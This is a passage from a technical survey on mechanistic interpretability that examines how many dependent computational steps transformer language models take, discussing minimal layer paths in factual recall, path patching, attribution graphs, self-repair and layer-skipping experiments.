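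These lengths are similar to what Google DeepMind's interpretability team found for a narrower task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. The team reduced this task to a model of five MLP layers, from layer 2 to layer 6.

The second search found a different path in 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen, though the two paths can share layers. Because the search always takes the longest jump, it tends to find late paths when nothing blocks a long jump. Without Gates in the skipped layers, the alternative paths had similar lengths but ended even later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen.

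Hochman and colleagues infer that the amount of computation is an intrinsic property of the task, while its location depends on the intervention. Their own results for alternative paths are evidence against this. In Llama, the primary path averages about five layers and the alternative about eight and a half, for facts from the same set of prompts. Path length also varies with the type of fact. Naming a continent sometimes takes fewer layers than naming a company's headquarters, but the ranking of fact types differs between the two models and between primary and alternative paths. An intrinsic property of the task, such as the depth it requires, would not change with the model or the path.

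### Layers that pass information on

A layer on the path may be necessary because it transforms the name's state for the next layer, or because later tokens read the name there. To distinguish these roles, Hochman and colleagues give a path layer Gates's state as input, then restore Merkel's state as its output at the name. The next path layer receives its usual input, but later tokens that read the name at this layer read Gates's state. If the model still gives the answer for Merkel, the layer was needed only to transform the name's state.

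In Llama, 50.1% of primary paths had at least one layer that needed to pass information on. These paths had a mean length of 7.4, compared with 4.4 for the others. The share was 63.8% for Qwen's primary paths and above 80% for both models' alternative paths. Later tokens therefore often gather information about the name at several depths. Some of these transfers may run in parallel, in which case counting every layer on the path overstates the longest chain of dependent steps. About 15% of all paths needed a transfer at layer 0, which Hochman and colleagues did not expect because the name has had almost no processing there and the attribute should not yet be available.

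They also tested whether the state at the end of the path is enough by itself. The table gives the share of primary paths for which each intervention made the model answer wrongly.

| What the model finds at the name's tokens | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The normal path, then Gates above the end layer | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Gates up to the end layer, then Merkel's final state | 44.5% | 56.1% |
| Merkel's final state on the path and above it, Gates in the gaps | 34.5% | 53.2% |
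| Merkel's final state in every layer | 37.0% | 62.7% |

The first row confirms that later tokens still read the name above the end layer. The second shows that Merkel's final state often fails without the earlier ones. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model also uses the earlier states. Interference from Gates could explain some of these failures, but not those in the last row, where Gates is absent.

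The intervention in the last row gives the early layers a vector that normally arises only later. In Qwen, it failed more often than the intervention in the second row, even though it removed all the competing information. Some of these failures probably come from the unusual input. The test with restored outputs is better evidence that earlier states matter, because it leaves the name's own computation intact.

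### Several necessary layers, one dependent step

A minimal path of three layers may not contain three dependent steps, even if it has been identified perfectly. Suppose that layers 2, 4 and 5 each read the name's embedding and independently add 0.4 to the evidence for "German", and that the model gives this answer when the total exceeds 1. Together the three layers add 1.2, but removing any one of them lowers the total to 0.8, and the model fails. The set is therefore minimal even though all three layers could run at the same time.

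Models combine facts additively in some places. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, promote things associated with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Others promote countries in general, including Italy and Spain. Italy is the top prediction because both groups promote it, although neither contribution may be enough alone. These heads act at the final token, so they don't show that layers at the name's tokens also combine facts additively.

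Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched exhaustively for minimal sets of neurons using two-hop questions, including one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons at the last token and replaced their values with those from a prompt that asked only for the first hop. This usually changed the preferred answer from the second hop (Scar, in this example) to the first (Simba). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen3 1.7B and 8 in Llama 3.2 1B. The neurons' effects were nearly additive. A rescaled sum of the individual effects typically explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted clearly. So several neurons can all be needed mainly because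 the answer changes only when their total effect crosses a threshold.

There is also some evidence for dependence at the name's tokens. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons that respond to a particular person or thing, located in layers 0 to 5 of a 28-layer model for 99% of the entities tested. Suppressing such a neuron selectively impaired recall about its entity in 131 of 200 cases. This fits a sequence of at least two steps: the model identifies the entity, then looks up its attributes. Hochman and colleagues looked for an explicit identification step with Patchscopes, but recovered the full name along only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. Patchscopes may have missed the step in the rest, or the model may retrieve the attribute without forming a separate representation of who the person is.

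To separate a chain from a sum, an experimenter would have to test whether each layer on the path uses what the earlier ones wrote. For layers 4 and 8 in the Merkel example, this could work as follows:

1. Save what layer 4 adds to the name's state for Merkel and for Gates.
2. Recompute layer 8's addition from an input that contains layer 4's addition for Gates.
3. Put the recomputed addition into the Merkel run, where layer 4's own addition for Merkel stays in the stream.

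If the answer changes, layer 8 relied on layer 4. Repeating this for every pair gives a map of which layers rely on which, and the number of layers in the longest chain is the number of dependent steps. That number would be one in the example with three additions of 0.4, and three if each layer needed the one before. If two earlier layers supplied the same information, the experimenter would have to change both at once to see that a later layer used it.

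A cruder test would give every layer on the path the same embedding and add up the results. If this still produced the answer, it would show that one round is enough, but a failure could just mean that layer 8 can't use a raw embedding, which it never normally receives.

Hochman and colleagues ran neither test, so their figures are consistent with a wide range of chain lengths. Llama's primary paths contain 4.91 layers on average, not counting the embedding. If these layers contribute independently, the longest chain of dependent steps could be a single layer. If each layer depends on the one before, and each MLP also depends on the attention output of its own layer, the chain could be almost ten sublayers long.

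### Smaller sets and backup routes

A greedy search may miss the smallest set. Suppose the model can jump from the embedding to layer 2 or layer 4. It can go straight from layer 2 to layer 9, but from layer 4 it has to go through layers 6 and 8 first. The search takes the longer first jump, to layer 4, and returns layers 4, 6, 8 and 9, when layers 2 and 9 would have been enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a set of three components fails if any one is removed but works if a particular two are removed together.

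The search doesn't fully test single removals either. It rejects a jump while all the layers above are running, but the finished path skips some of those layers, and the jump might work once they are skipped. For primary paths, testing every subset would be practical because there are typically about six layers up to the end layer in Llama and nine in Qwen, which makes 64 or 512 subsets per prompt.

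Even an exhaustive search may return several smallest sets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Each component is sufficient alone, so there are two smallest sets and no reason to prefer one. But when the input is 0, setting either component to 1 changes the output to 1, so the output depends on both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) reports multiple circuits that reproduced the network's behavior without error, in networks small enough to list every candidate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports similar interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

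The alternative paths in factual recall may be backups of this kind. Locking shows that in a normal run the model can answer without processing the name after the primary end layer, so it doesn't need the later part of an alternative path. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that these paths could be remnants of training that the model never uses on its own. Models can also compensate when an experimenter disables a component, which complicates any test by removal. The later layers can at least sometimes work with input from a different path. Hochman and colleagues joined the start of a primary path to the end of an alternative one, and for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, at least one such hybrid worked.

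Additive contributions can make a path longer than used depth, but redundancy can also make it shorter. This is because the search skips as many layers as it can, whereas used depth concerns a normal run. If the model usually refines Merkel's state in layer 3 but can still give the answer without doing so, layer 3 may not appear on the path.

### Unusual inputs and lucky paths

Isolating sends layer 4's output directly to layer 8, which normally receives the output of layer 7. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce internal states unlike those of normal runs. These states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and still produce the expected answer.

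Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily an intervention can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every normal test prompt. On a task about "he" and "she", they tested a method that optimizes its interventions. When the pathways' activity was visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly from the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting with an optimized method. Checking for out-of-range neurons can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal. Liu and Chen did not test jumps between layers, so we don't know how large the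 problem is for minimal paths.

Another risk is that a search that checks each sequence of layers against the correct answer may find one that selects it by chance. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate sequence of skipped and repeated layers for each question. All six of their models reached exactly 95.8% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, though their normal accuracy ranged from 24.8% to 76.0%. This uniformity suggests that the search often tried sequences until one happened to select the right option. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, call this a multiple-comparisons trap. They ran their own search on visual puzzles converted to text. When they reordered the answer options, two-thirds of the apparently valid sequences failed.

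Accidental success is less likely in Hochman and colleagues' test, because the model has to produce one particular word from its whole vocabulary. It is still possible, because a prompt about a mother tongue or a continent has few plausible answers and the search tries many jumps. Testing each finished path with a second counterfactual name or a reworded prompt would show how many paths succeeded by accident.

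### Only the name, and only one fact

The end layer is the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. In Llama this is about layer 5 of 32 on average, but the model still has to extract the attribute at later tokens and move it to the final position. When the name comes before the relation, as in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model may also retrieve part of the fact at those later tokens. The path does not include any dependent steps at these later tokens.

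Each prompt also asks for only one fact, so the results describe part of a single hop. They suggest that even this part usually involves several layers, but dividing 32 layers by five would not give the number of hops that Llama can chain. The bridge entity in a two-hop question has no tokens in the prompt, so the experimenter would have to isolate layers at the positions where the model retrieves and uses that entity. Those positions may differ between questions.

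## The length of causal paths through attention heads and MLPs

The minimal paths of Hochman and colleagues illustrate that an answer can need several layers that don't depend on one another. To count dependent steps, researchers have to check which attention heads and MLPs use the outputs of earlier ones, and whether the answer relies on those connections. A chain of such connections is a causal path. Its length measures used depth more directly than the number of necessary layers does, but it depends on what counts as a component and how strong a connection must be to be included.

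### Routes through a residual network

Measuring path length goes back to Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Information can go through each block of a residual network or around it, so each block doubles the number of routes, and $n$ blocks have $2^n$. Of these, $\binom{n}{k}$ go through exactly $k$ blocks, so the lengths follow a binomial distribution with mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$.

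A 32-layer transformer such as Llama 3.1 8B has 64 sublayers and so $2^{64}$ routes, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. The mean route length is 32 sublayers, with a standard deviation of 4. About 97% of the routes go through 24 to 40 sublayers, and only one goes through all 64. Separate attention heads and token positions multiply the number of routes. Like the bounds on circuit depth, these figures follow from the architecture alone, so they don't show which routes a trained model uses.

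### Deletion and reordering in image networks

Veit and colleagues tested trained networks that classify images. Their main example was a residual network with 110 layers, mostly arranged in 54 blocks of two, that sorted small photographs into ten categories. Removing any single block hardly affected its accuracy, except for a few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network of an older design, without connections that bypass layers, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rate rose smoothly as they removed more blocks or swapped more random pairs. It was around 20% with ten blocks missing, compared with about 6% for the intact network.

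They compare this behavior to that of an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined by vote and which can lose a few members without much harm. Removing blocks mainly destroys long routes. If $d$ of $n$ blocks are removed, a fraction $\binom{n-d}{x} / \binom{n}{x}$ of the routes of length $x$ remains. With ten of 54 blocks removed, about 34% of five-block routes remain, but only 1.5% of 17-block routes and 0.04% of 27-block routes.

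Veit and colleagues also measured how much routes of each length contribute to training. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much a small change at one point would change the error. For each length, they measured the gradient that reached the input along a randomly chosen route, and repeated this 1,000 times. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with length. They then multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of routes of that length. Almost all of the total came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of all routes.

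Another experiment tested whether short routes are enough for training. Each batch of images went through 23 randomly chosen blocks of a new network, so the routes were 11.5 blocks long on average. The network's error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% of a network trained normally. But each batch still went through 23 blocks in sequence, so the network could learn chains twice as long as the average route.

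Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, limited depth more strictly by building shallow networks whose blocks run several functions in parallel. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error rate of 6.42%, almost the same as the published 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer network did worse, at 7.37%. The task therefore requires no more than about 14 sequential layers at this level of accuracy, although the 110-layer network could still have learned a longer chain.

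### Why the routes don't simply add up

In a network with two blocks and input $y_0$, the second block adds $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$. If $f_2$ is linear, this equals $f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))$, and the output is the sum of the four routes' contributions. Nonlinear blocks can't be split up this way. Suppose $f_1(x) = 2x$, $f_2(x) = x^2$ and the input is 1. The first block adds 2, the second receives 3 and adds 9, and the output is 12. Calculated separately, the four routes contribute 1, 2, 1 and 4, which makes 8. The missing 4 is the cross term from squaring $1 + 2$, so it belongs to no single route.

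Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive an expansion that does hold for smooth nonlinear blocks. If a factor $\lambda$ scales the output of each block $F_i$, the final state is

$$z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F'_j(z)\,F_i(z) + \mathcal{O}(\lambda^3)$$

The third term describes pairs of blocks. It contains the derivative $F'_j(z)$ instead of the composition $F_j(F_i(z))$, so the effect of block $i$ through block $j$ depends on the rest of block $j$'s input. Dherin and Munn regard the expansion as confirmation of the ensemble view, though the ensemble's members are not simply short networks cut out of the long one. Because attention, MLPs and normalization are all nonlinear, the strength of a route through a transformer varies with the input, and researchers have to measure it for a particular input.

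A route's share of the gradient also doesn't show how much an answer depends on it. Suppose a unit outputs 1 whenever its input is above zero, and its input is currently 5. A small change in the input has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but the answer may still depend on that 1. A route that supplies only a small part of the score can also determine the answer. If short routes raise the scores of "Austin" and "Houston" by 10 points each, a long route that adds 1 point to "Austin" makes it the answer. The calculation by Veit and colleagues also doesn't account for gradients along different routes, which may cancel out.

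### Path patching

Path patching tests whether an answer relies on a particular connection. It generalizes the test suggested earlier for layers 4 and 8 of the Merkel path. The experimenter chooses a sender and a later receiver, each of which may be an attention head or an MLP, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and an altered one, and save the output of every component.
2. Recompute the receiver's output on the original prompt, using the sender's output from the altered run and all other outputs from the original run.
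3. Run the original prompt again with the receiver's recomputed output, let later components respond, and measure the change in the answer.

In the serial toy network from the first section, layer 1 writes 6 when the input is 3 and 10 when the input is 5. With input 3, changing the 6 to 10 only where layer 2 reads it makes layer 2 write 20 instead of 12, and the output rises from 18 to 26. In the parallel version, the same change leaves the output at 18. Ordinary activation patching changed the output of both versions because it also altered what layer 1 sends directly to the output.

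For a longer chain, the experimenter repeats step 2, using each receiver's recomputed output as the altered input for the next. The number of possible connections is a practical obstacle. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,056 heads and MLPs, which form more than half a million pairs in which one could read the other. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with gradients. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, score individual components in this way, using

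$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c$ is the output of component $c$ on the original prompt $x$ or the altered prompt $x'$, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The method averages the gradient over $m = 5$ points on a line between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point may be close to zero even if the component matters.

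### An induction head as a two-step path

Elhage and colleagues described a simple chain of two attention heads that lets a model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions someone called Marlow Quill, and the word "Marlow" appears again later. A model can predict "Quill" even if it never met the name in training:

1. At the word "Quill", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and records that it was "Marlow".
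2. At the second "Marlow", a head in a later layer searches for a position whose previous token was "Marlow". It finds "Quill" and copies that word to the output.

The later head, called an induction head, can't find the right position without the earlier head's result, so the path has two dependent steps. Path patching can confirm this by changing the recorded name from "Marlow" to another name only in the induction head's input. The head should then fail to find the right position, and the model should stop predicting "Quill".

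But the word "Quill" itself reaches the output through the induction head alone. The earlier head affects only where the induction head attends. A method that holds attention patterns fixed will therefore find a path with one head instead of two.

Heads may also be the wrong unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple parts and finds that the parts in its attention layers typically span several heads. Some of these multi-head parts attend to the previous token. If several heads share step 1, a search that tests one head at a time could find several weak paths and discard them all.

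### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps many connections at once for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in five steps:

1. They train a transcoder, a network that imitates the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas.
2. They run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs, but keep the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model. Error nodes supply whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
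3. They calculate the connection from each source $s$ to each target $t$ as $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight.
4. They remove nodes and connections with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. They suppress or add features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts what happens.

Holding attention and normalization fixed makes the connections between features linear, so each feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections, with no cross terms. This holds only for the prompt being analyzed.

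Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they hide influences that act by changing those patterns, like that of the earlier head in the induction example. When an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected which tokens the heads attended to. They also held attention fixed when they tested the graphs, so those tests couldn't reveal the missing influence.

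Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a path traced back to one stops there, however many steps the model took before it. In one comparison of two transcoders, the input tokens accounted for 61% of the influence on the output with one transcoder and 37% with the other, and error nodes accounted for the rest.

To calculate the average path length, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the connections into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1, then define a path's strength as the product of its connections. For an 18-layer model, they report an average of 3.7 connections between an input token and the output when each MLP has its own transcoder, and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later MLP outputs. An average of 2.3 connections means that about 1.3 features lie between the token and the output. Path length undercounts the sublayers involved, since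 a single connection can go through several attention heads in a row.

The difference comes partly from relays. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the per-layer transcoders contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them all with features in layer 1. If the relays only amplify a signal, merging them gives a better count of the distinct operations, though it discards evidence about how many layers had to run in order. In this case, merging may also lose part of the computation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how it works.

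Long paths were also less reliable than single connections. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the simplified model were fairly similar to those in the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### The longest path above a threshold

An average path length can hide a long path that the answer relies on. For used depth, a better measure is the longest path whose strength reaches some threshold $\tau$:

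$$D_\tau = \max\Big\{\,|P| : \prod_{e \in P} w_e \geq \tau\Big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of features on path $P$, and $w_e$ is the share of a node's input that comes through connection $e$. The table lists every path in an invented graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has two Texas features, one in layer 5 and one in layer 9, and a feature in layer 14 that promotes the answer "Austin".

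| Path to the output | Strength | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas (5) → Texas (9) → Austin (14) | 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 3 |
| Dallas → Texas (9) → Austin (14) | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 2 |
| Dallas → Texas (5) → Austin (14) | 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 2 |
| capital → Austin (14) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 1 |
| Dallas, directly | 0.20 | 0 |
| capital, directly | 0.30 | 0 |

The longest path has three features with a threshold of 0.05 but only one with a threshold of 0.15, where the model appears not to use Texas at all. Merging the two Texas features combines the first three paths into a single path with two features and a strength of 0.30, so the longest path has two features at either threshold. Before merging, the average path length, weighted by strength, is only 0.9 features.

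Multiplying the shares penalizes long paths. A chain of ten connections that each supply 80% of the next node's input has a strength of only 0.11. The experimenter could instead apply the threshold to each connection separately, but then a chain of ten connections with shares of 0.3 would pass a threshold of 0.25, although its overall strength is about 0.000006.

Using larger units can make paths appear that don't exist. Suppose one feature in layer 4 feeds a feature in layer 7, and a different feature in layer 7 feeds one in layer 10. The longest path has two features. If whole layers are the units, layer 4 feeds layer 7 and layer 7 feeds layer 10, which looks like a chain of three even though nothing from layer 4 reaches layer 10.

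### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The prompt in the invented graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it. In the paper's simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also activate the Austin features by a path that bypasses Texas.

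Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas and Austin features but left the "capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence that the model uses the intermediate result, because the prompt still said Dallas and the shortcut still favored Austin. The experiment establishes two dependent lookups, but not how many sublayers they took, since each group of features can span several layers.

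The same method can also reveal parallel paths. Ameisen and colleagues studied how the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features for sports and features for Jordan promoted "basketball" along separate paths. Suppressing either group of features strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less.

Addition combines parallel and serial steps. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step after the two numbers reach the same token. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, so the inputs for these two pairs have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs exceed the feature's threshold, at least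 one of the others must too, and the feature would respond to a wrong sum. The graph contains the necessary intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

These examples show that such chains occur, but not how common they are or how long they usually get. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes.

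### How circuits spread over the layers

A circuit is a set of components and connections responsible for a behavior. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They took the highest-scoring components for each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples.

The top 1% of components lay mostly in the early and middle layers, except for addition in the Gemma 2 models, where they lay mostly in the last few layers. Larger circuits were spread more evenly over the network. The results also depended on the scoring method. Circuits found with relevance patching lay in later layers than those found with the averaged gradient described above. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for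 the averaged gradient's circuits for two different tasks.

A circuit that spans many layers need not contain a long path. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, one per layer, and 208 attention heads. The top 10% of these components, ranked by averaged gradient, are almost all MLPs, so they come from nearly every layer whatever the task. Across the models, removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own, which suggests that many of these components aren't specific to one task. Li and Subramani select components by their individual scores and don't test whether one depends on another, so the components could work largely in parallel.

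Circuits made of smaller units describe a task more specifically but vary more between examples. The shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's own circuit when the units were heads and MLPs, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. A path traced through neurons on one prompt may therefore not reappear on another prompt for the same task, even if the model takes the same number of steps on both.

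### Backup heads that hide a path

Patching can miss a path if other components compensate for the change, an effect researchers call self-repair. A well-known example comes from the circuit that lets GPT-2 small complete sentences like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo". Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. If an experimenter disables them, other heads, called backup name movers, copy it instead.

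Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show how badly compensation can distort the results. When they patched heads without preventing it, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 on the difference between the logits of the two names, compared with 0.14 for the main name movers. A search with a threshold of 0.5 would have kept the backups and discarded the heads that the model normally relies on. They then repeated the measurement while holding various sets of later components at their original values so they could not compensate. On average, the effect was 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

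Path patching already holds other components fixed when it recomputes the receiver, but later components can still compensate in step 3. Holding them fixed as well gives a better measure of the path that the model relies on in a normal run. Letting them respond shows whether the model can produce the answer without that path. For example, a model might normally go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but use a direct association between Dallas and Austin when an experimenter suppresses Texas. The answer would stay the same, so the two-step path would appear unused.

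## Skipping, reordering and running layers in parallel

Path patching can test whether one attention head or MLP relies on another, but a large model has too many such pairs to test one by one. An 80-layer model has only 3,160 pairs of layers, so researchers can test them all by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much each later layer's contribution changes. They also delete, reorder or parallelize many layers at once and check how well the model still works. These experiments are coarser than path patching because they treat each layer as a single unit.

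### The effect of one layer on another

Csordás and colleagues run a prompt normally, then run it again without layer $s$, so that layer $s+1$ receives the residual stream that layer $s$ would have received. If $h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run and $\bar{h}_l$ is the stream in the altered run, the relative change in what layer $l$ adds is

$$\Delta_{s \to l} = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert_2}$$

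A score of 0 means that layer $l$ adds the same thing as before. The score is 1 if the layer now adds nothing, and it can exceed 1 if the layer adds something very different. In the serial toy network from the first section, skipping layer 1 makes layer 2 add 0 instead of 12, so the score is 1. In the parallel version, layer 2 adds 12 either way, so the score is 0.

The measure has three versions:

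- **Effects passed on through other layers.** This is the procedure above. The layers between $s$ and $l$ also respond to the skip, and layer $l$ receives their changes. If layer 2 uses layer 1's output and layer 3 uses only layer 2's, skipping layer 1 still changes layer 3.
- **Direct effects.** The experimenter subtracts what layer $s$ added from the input to layer $l$, keeps everything else from the normal run, and recomputes layer $l$ alone. In the same example, this links layer 1 to layer 2 and layer 2 to layer 3, but not layer 1 to layer 3.
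- **Effects on later tokens.** The experimenter skips layer $s$ only up to a chosen position in the text and measures the change only after that position. This detects results that the model computes at one token and uses at another.

The direct version is the most useful for tracing a chain, because it does not count an indirect influence as a separate connection.

### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

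Csordás and colleagues applied these tests to Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often changed what later layers added. Layers in the second half had little effect on one another, and all but a few at the very top had almost no effect on later tokens. Yet skipping them changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping earlier layers did.

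If a layer matters for the output but not for later layers, it must act mainly through what it adds to the residual stream. Such layers could all read the stream at the middle of the network and run in parallel. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction for the current token. The logit lens supports this, since its predictions begin to approach the model's final ones at about the same depth.

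In a fixed text, the top layer can't affect later tokens because no attention above it carries its output forward. This explains part of the result for later tokens, but not why the effect is already so small at layer 41, which has 39 layers above it.

Qwen 3 32B divides its layers differently. Its early layers hardly used one another's results from earlier tokens. Information began to move between tokens at around layer 40, and a single layer gathered most of what the previous layers had computed.

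A low score also doesn't prove that a connection is unimportant, because the formula measures only the size of a change, not its effect on the answer. Suppose a layer normally adds the vector (10, 1), and only the second number affects the answer. If skipping an earlier layer changes this to (10, 0), the score is only about 0.10, even though the layer no longer adds anything that affects the answer.

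A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is combining results. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open-source models. A layer that cancels part of the previous layer's contribution depends on it, so the two form a chain of dependent steps. But that chain may not help the model reach, say, the second hop of a question.

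### What a maximum over ten prompts can support

For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues report the highest score at any token in any of the ten prompts. They chose the maximum because a model might use some layers only rarely, when a problem requires a deep computation, and an average would hide this. For example, if the score were 0.9 at one token and 0.05 at 999 others, the average would be 0.051.

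A low maximum is therefore better evidence of independence than a low average, because no token in the sample showed a large effect. But the sample is small. If one problem in ten required a certain deep computation, a random sample of ten would include no such problem 35% of the time. If one in a hundred did, that would happen 90% of the time. GSM8K also comes with step-by-step solutions, and if the prompts included them, predicting each token might have required little serial computation.

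High maxima are harder to interpret because a single unusual token can produce one, and the maxima for different pairs of layers may come from different tokens. Layer 5 might affect layer 12 in one problem, and layer 12 might affect layer 20 in another, without any token relying on a chain from 5 to 12 to 20. The strong effects in the first half of Llama therefore don't show that its layers form a 40-step chain.

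### The term that parallel layers lose

Running two neighboring layers in parallel tests whether the model can do without the connection between them. Let $A_k$ and $F_k$ be the attention sublayer and MLP of layer $k$, including their normalization. With input $x$, the layer adds

$$f_k(x) = A_k(x) + F_k\big(x + A_k(x)\big)$$

The normal output of layers $k$ and $k+1$ is

$$y = x + f_k(x) + f_{k+1}\big(x + f_k(x)\big)$$

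If both layers read $x$, the output becomes

$$\hat{y} = x + f_k(x) + f_{k+1}(x)$$

The difference between the two is

$$y - \hat{y} = f_{k+1}\big(x + f_k(x)\big) - f_{k+1}(x)$$

This is the part of layer $k+1$'s contribution that depends on layer $k$. Dividing its length by the length of layer $k+1$'s normal contribution gives the score $\Delta_{k \to k+1}$ defined above. Skipping layer $k$ therefore measures the size of this term, and running the two layers in parallel shows how well the model performs without it.

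Deleting and swapping layers change other terms as well, as the toy networks illustrate:

| Change | State after both layers | Serial version, input 3 | Parallel version, input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$ | 18 | 18 |
| Run both in parallel | $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x)$ | 6 | 18 |
| Swap them | $x + f_2(x) + f_1(x + f_2(x))$ | 6 | 18 |
| Delete layer 1 | $x + f_2(x)$ | 0 | 12 |

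Only deletion harms the parallel version, because it also removes layer 1's direct contribution to the output. Damage from deleting a layer is therefore poor evidence that later layers depend on it.

### Deleting or swapping single layers

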